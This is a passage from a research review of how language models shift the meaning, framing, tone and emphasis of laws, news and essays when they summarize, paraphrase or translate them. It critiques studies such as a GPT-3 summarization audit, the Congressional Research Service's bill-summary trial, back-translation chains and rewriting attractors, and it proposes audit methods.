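Documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO, kept their values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated among many countries is less prone to change. But these documents mostly endorse the same values as English-language writing, so a pull toward American opinion would barely change them. Many websites also reproduce them, which would make them easier for a model to restate. Testing the explanation would require negotiated texts that contradict majority American views and single-country texts that agree with them.

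### Why GPT-3's outputs are weak evidence of a lean

The version of GPT-3 that Johnson and colleagues used had little or no post-training, so "TL;DR" worked as a cue to continue the text rather than as an instruction to summarize it. On internet forums, people write "TL;DR" before a blunt one-line version of their own post, often with a joke or an opinion. A plea to contact one's representatives is a plausible continuation of a web page about gun control. GPT-3's summary also included a ban on semi-automatic weapons, which was part of Australia's actual reforms but was not in the passage. This suggests that GPT-3 was continuing a familiar argument about guns instead of condensing the text.

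That makes the study better evidence about GPT-3's training text than about summarization. Johnson and colleagues partly treat it that way, since they call the model a historical artefact and don't claim that it held fixed values. The result is still somewhat relevant to newer models, which start from similar pre-training but then learn to follow instructions.

The choice of texts also made the expected finding more likely. A text that starts far from majority American opinion has more room to move toward it than away from it. Even a model that replaced passages with random opinions from the internet would often seem to Americanize them. The study lacks a control set of American texts, such as a state law that protects gun owners. If GPT-3 turned one in six summaries of that law into a plea for gun control, the changes would be serious, but they would not all be shifts toward American views.

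Some of the labels go beyond the words GPT-3 received. In the Merkel passage, she expresses sympathy for refugees and says that Germany must treat them according to principles from its constitution. The researchers labeled it with the value that financially stable countries have a moral obligation to take refugees in, which she never says there. A summary could omit that value and still keep everything she says in the excerpt. Likewise, nothing in the few lines from de Beauvoir shows that she is being ironic, and a reader who didn't know the book might take them as plain description. Step 2 of the audit therefore limits the auditor to the words supplied.

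The paper's English version of the Merkel passage reverses one of her statements. In German, she says that most of her listeners fortunately do not know the exhaustion of fleeing for their lives. The English omits "fortunately not", so the sentence means that they do know it. GPT-3's published summaries of the speech are in German, so this error may not have affected any of the runs, but a reader who checks the summaries against the English would be relying on a mistranslation.

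The survey evidence for this case also isn't a direct comparison, because the paper sets the 32 percent of Americans who thought immigration increases unemployment beside the 49.9 percent of Germans who disagreed. Some German politicians, including Merkel's Bavarian allies, wanted a cap on refugee numbers in 2015, so a summary that calls for limits would not necessarily sound American to a German.

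Johnson and colleagues defend the small numbers by arguing that rare outputs matter when millions of people use a model. A one-in-six chance of a reversed law would be alarming, but one case in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 64 percent. OpenAI was also changing the model without notice during the tests, and the team noticed better answers from July onward. That version of GPT-3 no longer exists, so nobody can rerun it to measure the rate.

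A replication on a current model would keep the original passages and add texts with majority American values. It would use a plain request for a summary as well as "TL;DR", run each text at least 60 times, and give the outputs to coders who don't know which direction of drift the researchers expect. Running the same texts through a model before and after post-training would show whether post-training had removed the tendency or only changed it.

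### The trial at the Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research arm of the US Congress, writes summaries of bills. It published 5,407 of them in fiscal 2025, according to its parent institution, the Library of Congress (2026). It also has a large backlog. In March 2024, Robert Newlen, then its interim director, told a House panel that CRS was looking at developing five models to help. FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reported that CRS had already reviewed examples from Politico, a news company that sells AI-written bill summaries to subscribers, and that Newlen said they "did not pass the test".

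CRS's own trial also produced few acceptable summaries. On 25 June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that the service had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that under 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The political news service Legis1 puts the number of AI-written summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 were acceptable.

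None of these accounts names the six models, but the 3 percent rate probably describes general-purpose models rather than a system built to summarize bills. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) told appropriators in March that the Library's AI work, with bill summaries as the top priority, had to rely on existing public models. When a representative asked at the June hearing whether CRS would build its own, Donfried answered that the Library could train a model on legislative data if Congress paid for the necessary platform (Committee on House Administration, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*).

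It doesn't describe any single model either. If the figures of 1,000 bills and 3,000 summaries are both right, each bill had three summaries on average, so the six models can't all have summarized every bill. Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Newlen had called the results mixed at a budget hearing earlier in the year, with "some models successful, some not". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "successful" meant something much looser, because if each model wrote 500 summaries and a single model wrote all the acceptable ones, that model would still have failed more than 82 percent of the time.

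How bad that is depends on the standard. If a summary had to satisfy all four criteria, and passing one had no bearing on passing another, a model could satisfy each criterion 41 percent of the time and still pass overall in under 3 percent of cases:

0.41⁴ ≈ 0.028

In practice, a summary that fails on accuracy will often fail on relevance too, so the separate rates might be lower than that. The reports also include no comparable figure for human analysts. CRS presumably reviews analysts' first drafts, and the share that pass unchanged would be a fairer baseline than perfection.

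For interpretive drift, the missing breakdown is a bigger problem than the missing names. A summary that misstates a date fails on accuracy, and one that presents a tax cut as relief for families might fail on objectivity, but the published rate counts both as failures. Even a separate rate for objectivity failures wouldn't show whether the summaries lean one way. The trial is therefore strong evidence that Congress could not use these models' summaries unreviewed, but not evidence of any consistent slant in them.

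It is also an average over two years in which models improved quickly, and that period ended before the newest models came out. CRS plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If CRS published the model version, date and audit marks for each failed summary, researchers could use the comparison to look for systematic drift across hundreds of bills, with professional human summaries as a baseline.

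CRS has divided the work into smaller steps. Donfried told the committee that a first tool could identify the bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts know which to summarize first. She said CRS mostly needs help with bills that never get that far. If AI writes only the summaries of those bills, anyone comparing published human and AI summaries will also be comparing major bills with minor ones. For a fair comparison, CRS would need to have both summarize the same bills.

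Congressional offices are already using AI, before the outcome is known. FedScoop reported that, in the same week as the hearing, an amendment summary that Representative Anna Paulina Luna had submitted to the House Rules Committee turned out to contain the words "Claude responded". Luna said that most staff use AI.

### Framing in news summaries

Larger studies of slanted summaries use news. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies framing, the selection and emphasis that suggest how readers should judge an event. It examines 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. In one case, the human summary reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary says that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over such products. Both can be accurate, but the second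 tells the reader how serious the matter is.

A jury of three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. An expert in framing also labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury agreed moderately well with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The experts labelled as framed 77.8 percent of the summaries the jury called framed and 16.3 percent of those it called unframed.

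Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's counts. If the jury labels a share *q* of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*) = 0.163 + 0.615*q*

A system therefore gets a rate of 16.3 percent even if the jury never flags its summaries, and no system can exceed 77.8 percent.

People framed about 53 percent of their summaries of political news and 31 percent of those on health and science. Nearly all the most capable models framed political news more often than people did, and many also did so for health and science. These models included versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama that are now old. Smaller models often framed less than people did, partly because their summaries were too poor to suggest any view.

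Fine-tuning models on this collection of BBC summaries lowered their framing rates by between 8 and 19 points (the 95 percent interval). Within a family of models, the larger ones framed slightly less, so size alone doesn't explain why the most capable systems framed more than people did. The fine-tuned models had learned the BBC's restrained style, which is also the human baseline. A more opinionated newspaper would have provided a different baseline and perhaps a smaller gap between models and people.

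The correction is based on 320 expert labels, about 12 per system, that cover only model summaries, yet the study also applies it to human summaries. If the jury makes different mistakes on human prose, the correction could affect the main finding by creating a false gap between people and models or hiding a real one. A few hundred expert labels on human summaries would show whether the jury's mistakes differ.

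The larger limitation for studying drift is that a framed summary hasn't necessarily changed the meaning of its source. If the article itself calls the meat sales a scandal, the framed summary preserves that view and the human one tones it down. Like an MQM total, the labels also don't show which way a summary leans. Longer texts were modestly more likely to be labeled as framed (a correlation of 0.19), so an audit of laws should compare summaries of equal length.

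### Changes of tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compares the tone of summaries with the tone of their sources. Four small or older models summarized 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the tone of each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86 percent of cases, averaged over the models and the two collections.

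That headline figure doesn't show the direction of the shifts, but the detailed results do. This table totals the shifts toward and away from a neutral tone, as percentages of all summaries. It leaves out the few shifts directly between positive and negative.

| Model | Interviews: toward neutral | Interviews: away from neutral | Reviews: toward neutral | Reviews: away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
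| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.1 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 15.5 | 9.9 | 28.1 | 2.4 |

In the reviews, all four models flattened opinions much more often than they sharpened them. This may be partly because most reviewers like or dislike what they bought, which leaves few neutral reviews that a model could sharpen. In the interviews, three of the models flattened and sharpened opinions nearly equally often. The claim that models make everything blander is therefore true of the reviews but doubtful for the interviews.

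In Alessa and colleagues' tests on product reviews, the models softened both praise and criticism, and the two effects mostly cancelled out. The most common single shift was from positive to neutral, and the paper concludes that models tend to play down praise. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 7.9 percent of the reviews sound more positive and 8.1 percent more negative. Only Phi-3 mini had a clear net shift, with 10.7 percent more positive and 23.8 percent more negative.

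The study has no human summaries for comparison, and people might well change the tone of an interview as often as the models do. A long interview with angry and cheerful passages could count as neutral overall, while a two-sentence summary has room for only one of those tones.

Another of their results may matter more for statutes. When they divided each source into thirds and compared each third with the summary by embedding similarity, the summaries were on average closest to the first third. Depending on the model and collection, 4.0 to 7.6 percent of summaries were closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. This can be harmless in an interview, since the host usually introduces the subject first. But a statute often states its purpose in the opening sections and puts the exceptions, penalties and transitional rules later. A model with a bias toward the beginning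 would therefore report the law's aims and omit its limits because of their position, not their content. The auditor can test this by moving the exceptions to the front in half of the sources, if the law still makes sense in that order.

### Political lean and missing speakers

The Congressional Research Service already uses an AI tool to summarize public comments on proposed regulations and analyze their sentiment, according to the Library of Congress. Comments and parliamentary debates need a slightly different audit because they express the values of people who disagree. The auditor lists speakers or camps instead of provisions, and records what each asked for and how much of the source each takes up. The auditor then checks whether the summary drops a camp, softens its demand or attributes the demand to someone else.

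Two reasonable measures of political lean can give opposite answers about the same summary. Imagine a debate with ten speakers on the left, six in the centre and four on the right. Score them −1, 0 and +1. The average position is

(−10 + 0 + 4) / 20 = −0.3

A summary of a debate might mention three speakers from the left, three from the right and none from the centre. Their average position is zero, the centre of the scale, so a researcher who measures average position would report that the model moved the debate toward the centre. A researcher who counts speakers would report that centrists fell from 30 percent of speakers in the debate to none in the summary. Both reports would be correct, because the model balanced the two sides, as a journalist might when reporting a dispute, and left out the speakers who belonged to neither.

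A summary that mentions only centrists can have the same average position, zero, as one that balances left and right. A study of political lean should therefore always report each camp's share as well as the average. It also needs to distinguish a camp that was left out from one whose demands were softened. If a speaker who wanted to abolish a tax appears in the summary as wanting to "review" it, the camp's share stays the same even though its position has changed.

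How much of a summary each camp should get is a value judgment. A summary can divide space by number of speakers, speaking time or seats in parliament, or it can give every distinct argument equal space. Under the last standard, an objection raised by one speaker gets as much space as an argument repeated by ten. The choice matters even more for public comments, because a campaign can generate thousands of identical submissions. Researchers should therefore choose the standard in advance and report whether a different one changes the result.

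Speaking order can also make a model look politically biased. Large parties often speak first in a debate, so if models favour the beginning of a text, as Alessa and colleagues found, they will favour large parties even without a political bias. Shuffling the speeches before summarizing them separates the effect of speaking order from that of political bias, but it also separates replies from the speeches they answer. In a multilingual parliament, translation can add to the problem. The models that Lerner and Yvon tested translated the far left's speeches less well than those of the large mainstream groups, so a summary written from such translations would start with a poorer version of the far left's speeches.

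### How far results from news apply to laws

The news and review studies show that fluent summaries can change a text's emphasis without saying anything false. The same is probably true of laws, since a model summarizing a statute also has to choose what to include. But the rates from those studies don't carry over to laws. An accurate summary of a criminal code will sound negative, and "The police may not disperse an assembly" is worded as a prohibition but protects a freedom.

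Framing is harder to define for a law than for a news story. A statute may openly rank one value above another, as the Australian firearms law does, and a good summary has to repeat that ranking. *Frame In, Frame Out* would label many such summaries as framed. A summary's ranking needs to match the source's, and checking this requires comparing the two texts.

Laws also pose a difficulty that news articles don't, because many American bills are instructions for editing other laws. A bill might say only that section 4(b) of some act "is amended by striking 'may' and inserting 'shall'". To summarize it, a person looks up section 4(b) and explains what officials will now have to do. A model that receives only the bill can either repeat the instruction, which doesn't explain its effect, or guess at the rest. This could account for some of the failures at CRS, though the published figures aren't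 enough to confirm it. An audit of bill summaries should give the model both the bill and the law being amended, and count the amended provisions as part of the source.

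## Measuring drift in paraphrase and repeated rewriting

A paraphrase, unlike a summary, is supposed to keep all of a text's meaning and change only the words, so any change of meaning counts as drift. Rewriting also tends to happen more than once. A statute may pass through a translation, a plain-language version and a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it, and each step starts from the previous version, including any drift in it.

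### One round of editing

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts to three small commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku), with and without the expert comments. They tried five instructions (general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion) and used the students' own revisions as the baseline.

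The researchers embedded every draft and revision and plotted how far each essay moved. The students' revisions shifted the essays slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions shifted them further, mostly in one shared direction, into a region of the plot that contained no human essays. The essays moved in a shared direction with all three models, and the researchers report this even for minimal edits and grammar corrections.

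The exact instructions make this less surprising. The "minimal" prompt included the instruction "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a complete rewrite. Without the expert's comments, it produced an average shift of 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The prompt to revise for grammar produced shifts of only 0.04 and 0.05 on the same scale. With a second embedding model, the grammar shifts were between 0.010 and 0.013 without comments, and rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with them. But following the comments required changing the content, which conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar.

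Even a grammar edit can reverse a claim. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When Claude edited the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Many constitutions let the state restrict a right only if the benefit outweighs the harm, and the same error in such a clause would reverse the test a court has to apply.

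### What distance between embeddings can show

A researcher can put a number on the shared direction. Let *v*ᵢ be the embedding of revision *i* minus the embedding of its draft. Then

consistency = |average of the *v*ᵢ| / average of the |*v*ᵢ|

This equals 1 if all the essays move in parallel. If 86 essays moved equally far in random directions, it would be about 1/√86, or 0.11.

High consistency would show that the edits have something in common, which in these essays could easily be style. Under the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. If a model made every essay more formal and left every argument intact, the essays would still move in parallel. The maps also keep only the two dimensions along which the essays vary most, so an essay that lands in an empty region may just be written in a style that no student used.

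Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the shift as a move toward supporting self-driving cars. Some of their examples fit, but embeddings can't confirm this interpretation. Labeling each essay's conclusion before and after editing and applying McNemar's test would test it directly. A useful control would be to have people make some drafts more formal without changing the argument. If those essays move in the same direction as the models' revisions, the shift is at least partly stylistic.

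### Essays written with a model's help

The same paper reports a trial in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The researchers classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for the claim, argued against it or stayed neutral.

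The widely quoted figure of 70 percent comes from this comparison, in which the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This increase is relative. If 20 percent of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, the heavy users' share would have been 34 percent. The figure does not mean that 70 percent of essays were neutral or that 70 percent of writers changed their position. The paper's introduction blurs this distinction by describing a "70% change in the argumentative stance of essays".

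The trial also does not show that the model caused the neutrality. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem. The essays also had no source text, so the result concerns what people write with a model's help, not how a model changes an existing text. Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the control group, so user complaints may not reveal when a paraphrase changes the meaning.

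### Rules for AI conduct, reworded by a model

Few published studies check how a model rewords norms. One comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns from a written list of principles called a constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from sources such as the AI company Anthropic's constitution, public proposals and Schwartz's theory of values. A language model reworded each principle as "The assistant should ..." and then as an instruction for choosing between two answers, "Choose the response that ...".

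The researchers compared all 185 results with the originals, found that 88.5 percent needed no change, and corrected the other 21 or so. In one, the model had written "Choose the response that seems like a friend", and they changed it so that the assistant, not the response, would seem like a friend. The model had changed what the clause labels used for statutes call the bearer.

An error rate of about one in nine is high for text that will govern a system's behaviour, though with 185 principles the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 17 percent. The researchers describe the corrections as small but don't report in which direction the faulty versions changed the meaning. They also don't report how far separate checkers would agree, and a stricter checker might have corrected more. The paper illustrates the three stages with a rule that the AI should avoid sharing "personal user data".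 The next version says the assistant should not disclose "any personal information", a much broader ban that would cover a politician's date of birth.

The final format also changes the rules. "The assistant should not disclose personal information" forbids disclosure outright, whereas an instruction to choose the response that does not disclose it gives no guidance when both responses do. Kyrychenko and colleagues wanted this format because the training method needs it, so it would be unfair to count the change as the model's error. But anyone who treats the reworded list as equivalent to the original should know about the difference.

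### Translating a text out and back

Small changes that are hard to see in one rewrite may become visible when a model rewrites its own output many times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. They used 450 short texts from news stories, book summaries and film scripts. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what share of the new version's claims the original supported. Like other tests based on back-translation, this one can't show which step introduced an error.

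One chain of translations through Thai began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car. A similar change in a legal text would turn the person who owes a payment into the person entitled to it.

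The speed of the loss depended on both the language and the model. This table shows the average drop per round in the news stories' factual score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Language between English and English | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

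These figures are useful for comparing languages, but they can't be steady rates, because a score that starts at 1 cannot lose 0.038 in each of a hundred rounds. Most of the loss comes early. When the researchers mixed both models and routed each round through French and Thai, the score fell to 0.063 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it was in the models' training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since Thai is both distant from English and probably scarce in that data. Script alone doesn't explain the differences, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and still lost facts faster than French, German or Dutch.

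In the Thai chains, adding a better model barely slowed the loss of facts: a random mixture of Llama and Mistral lost them almost as fast as Mistral alone (0.035 per round). A stronger model in the middle of a chain translates the previous output, not the original, so even a careful translation carries over earlier errors.

Lowering the temperature reduced drift. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's score in French chains dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. The steady score still includes the errors from those two rounds, which later rounds repeat. Tighter prompts also helped. The strictest one, which told the model not to "add, omit, or modify any details", preserved more facts than a bare request to translate. Both tests used only 30 news stories.

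These were small models from 2023 and 2024. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a related test on 19 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026. They asked each model to change a document and then reverse the change, for example by splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. After 20 such instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9 out of 100 for similarity to the original, compared with 73.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5 for GPT-5.4 and 14.7 for GPT-4o. Newer models are much better, but these tasks are more demanding than paraphrase, so the scores don't predict how fast a current model would lose the content of a statute by rewording it.

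The researchers also found that models that score alike at first can separate later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two instructions, but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. Even with GPT-5.4 as the judge, general-purpose measures explained at most a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own scores, which they had designed for each type of document. A test that repeatedly rewrites a statute would likewise need clause-by-clause labels.

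### Where chains settle

If a model tends to change texts in a particular direction, repeated rewriting should bring different texts to a similar end state. Researchers who study how stories and customs change as people pass them on call this end state an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in chains of 50 steps. Six models, all now old, started from 20 human texts and rephrased them, took inspiration from them or continued them. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

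To estimate an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

They then treated the end of one chain as the start of another. The scores stop changing at the value *x* for which *x* = *I* + *sx*, so the attractor's position is *I*/(1 − *s*). Its strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the remaining distance to the attractor that each chain covers.

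Suppose that, for positivity on a scale from −1 to 1, the line is final = 0.2 + 0.6 × initial. The attractor is at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.4. A text that starts at −0.5 moves to −0.1 after one chain and to 0.14 after a second. A text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.74 after one chain. For normative texts, a researcher could replace positivity with a score for how far a clause favours the community over the individual. If clauses from both ends of that scale finished near the same point, that point's position would show which way the model leans.

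Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The attractors were weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text. They were also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Repeated rewriting might soften a scripture's curses and threats in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this. The attractors also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them.

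The method finds attractors everywhere partly because it reports one whenever *s* lies between −1 and 1. Noise in the scores can be enough to put *s* in that range. If software rates a text too high by accident, a perfect paraphrase will tend to score lower, making the fitted line flatter than it should be. However, the researchers found that estimates from the first ten steps matched the results after fifty, which makes it less likely that the attractors are only noise.

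Whether the wording itself settles depends on how much randomness the software allows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrase in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* and found that models soon alternated between two similar versions, even when the researchers changed the prompt or the model partway through. One chain began with a sentence about how the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". It settled on the filibuster stopping a simple majority from "dominating the minority". The opposition and the minority are different groups, because senators from the majority party can also oppose a bill.

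By contrast, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps at an ordinary temperature, and about two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which removes most of the randomness. Geng and colleagues also found quick repetition when the model always took the most likely word. A new sentence can repeat an earlier meaning, so these counts don't show whether the meaning had stopped changing.

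Content can also stabilize after heavy losses. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite a 195-word news article 100 times in sequence and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared early. The prompt asked the model to share "the important parts", so this was closer to repeated summary than to paraphrase. If models treat a statute's exceptions and conditions as they treated the hedges, repeated summarizing would remove them early but keep the rule.

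### From one pass to ten

In a chain, the accuracy of each copy matters more than the quality of the writing, according to *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026). A simple calculation shows how much. If each pass independently alters a share *p* of the clauses that are still intact, the share altered after *n* passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2 percent, the probability that a clause has changed after ten passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. In a statute of 200 clauses, one pass would alter four and ten passes about 37. After 35 passes, more than half would have changed.

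The calculation assumes that no later pass restores a clause. Suppose instead that each pass turns "shall" into "should" in 2 percent of clauses and "should" into "shall" in 0.5 percent. The changes balance when the share of clauses with "should" reaches

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80 percent

whatever the original law contained. This is an attractor, and it comes from a difference of only 1.5 percentage points in a single pass.

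Chains can therefore help to detect a small bias in one direction. With 100 clauses of each kind, one pass would on average change two clauses from "shall" to "should" and half a clause from "should" to "shall", which is too few to test. After ten passes, about 18 of the original "shall" clauses would have changed to "should", and four or five of the original "should" clauses to "shall". If both changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to four would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time. The researcher would still have to report the single-pass rate, because that is the rate that applies when someone asks for one paraphrase.

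Unlike in these calculations, damage in real chains comes in bursts. Laban and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the total loss came from occasional steps in which a document lost at least ten points at once. If one document in ten loses a fifth of its clauses in each pass and the others lose none, the average loss is still 2 percent per pass. But after ten passes, 35 percent of the documents are untouched and some are badly damaged, a difference that an average over many documents would hide.

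Losses also tend to slow down with repeated rewriting. After a pass or two, the text is in the model's usual wording, which it can reproduce more easily, and the most fragile clauses have already changed. Extrapolating from the first pass would therefore overstate the damage after ten. Extrapolating from short documents to long ones would understate it. After 20 instructions, GPT-5.4's score was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for those of about 10,000. In a statute, one altered definition can also change the meaning of every section that uses the term, even if the model copies those sections perfectly.

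Few laws will go through the same model ten times. A more typical chain might have three steps, such as a translation, a summary of it and a chatbot's answer based on the summary. If each step altered 2 percent of the clauses, the chain would alter about 6 percent, but the steps would have different error rates, and the summary would probably lose far more than the translation. A researcher studying such a chain should compare each step's output with the original law, because comparing it only with the previous step's output could make every change look minor.

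## Finding the cause of a shift and reducing it

If a model's translations weaken duties more often than they strengthen them, the right remedy depends on the cause. A glossary can correct a term that the model learned from the wrong legal tradition, but it won't stop a tendency to soften commands. To test a suspected cause, a researcher changes it and keeps the rest of the test the same.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
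|---|---|---|
| Mostly English training data | Versions of one model trained on different mixes of languages | Changes which language appears inside the model; effect on meaning unknown |
| Internal processing that leans on English | Direct translation, translation through English, and translation through a third language | English appears inside some models; no test on normative texts |
| Post-training toward caution | One model before and after post-training | Flatter tone in summaries of news and internet posts; no test on laws |
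| The instruction to simplify | A fidelity prompt and a simplification prompt for the same clauses | Conjecture |
| Real gaps between languages | Human translations of the same clauses | Well established for gender |

### English in the data and inside the model

Models overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax when they write in other languages, according to research reviewed in *I play of the cello* (2026). A likely cause is the training data, which was 89 percent English for Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites evidence that Llama-2 passes through English internally even when translating from French to Chinese. Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training in Japanese, defaults to Japanese instead. Because Swallow was built from Llama-2, this difference is good evidence that the training data determines the internal language.

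Researchers can look for such intermediate steps by reading the word a model would produce if its computation stopped partway. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied this technique to short phrases. When Llama 3 translated the German for "red apple" into French, the halfway prediction was the English word "apple", not "red". French word order, which puts the noun first, had therefore appeared before French vocabulary. Aya Expanse also predicted English words partway, but mGPT, whose training data had no dominant language, did not. mGPT is also about a sixth of the size of the other two, so the balance of languages may not be the reason.

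How much English a researcher finds in a model's internal states also depends on the technique. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared several techniques on the same models. English looked prominent when they read words off the internal states, but much less so when they compared those states with the ones typical of each language.

Neither technique shows whether the model's internal use of English changes the meaning. A better test would use distinctions that English lacks. Article 20 of Germany's constitution, for example, binds the executive and the courts to *Gesetz und Recht*, roughly "statute and law in the wider sense". French has a similar pair, *loi* and *droit*, but English often uses "law" for both. A researcher could have a model translate many such German clauses into French directly, then through English, then through Dutch,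 which keeps the distinction. The Dutch route is a control, because any extra step adds errors. If direct translation merged the two terms about as often as the English route did, and the Dutch route rarely merged them, the model's internal use of English would be a plausible cause of the merging.

Existing comparisons of this kind measure translation quality. *MultiSlav* tested systems that translate between Slavic languages through a bridge language such as English or Polish. On average, the best of them scored only 0.1 COMET points above direct translation, and they often did worse. A COMET score wouldn't show whether *Recht* had been translated as *loi*.

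*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested the effect of an English step directly, though in agents that carry out tasks. It gave four models a set of tools, including one for translating into English, and then removed that tool. Decisions became less alike across languages in the three models that had relied on it most, so translating into English had been making those models more consistent. An English step might also make translations more consistent by interpreting every legal tradition in English terms, but this is conjecture.

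### Before and after post-training

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) test the effect of post-training most directly in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They took two small open models that had learned to summarize from examples and trained them further on human preferences. They then measured the variance in the summaries' sentiment, which is low when summaries are uniformly neutral. At the standard setting, this variance fell from 0.210 to 0.121. The sentiment of the summaries also moved further from that of the sources. A second method of preference training had a somewhat smaller effect.

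The comparison is more convincing than the paper's explanation. Preference training usually includes a penalty for straying from the earlier version of the model, and Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of the flattening to this penalty. But the earlier version wrote the more expressive summaries, so a stronger penalty should preserve expression. Instead, the variance fell to 0.073 at the strongest penalty, and the paper doesn't resolve the conflict. Relaxing the penalty for emotional words recovered some of the lost variance, bringing it to between 0.158 and 0.167, but only someone who can retrain the model can do this. The sources were also Reddit posts and news stories, whereas a less expressive summary of a statute might still state every duty at full strength.

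Post-training doesn't shift all models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches them to follow requests. Llama became more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more inclined to follow the norms. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of 14 models and found that distinctions between moral foundations such as care and loyalty already exist after pre-training, and that post-training rearranges some of them. A lean in a finished model could therefore come from either pre-training or post-training.

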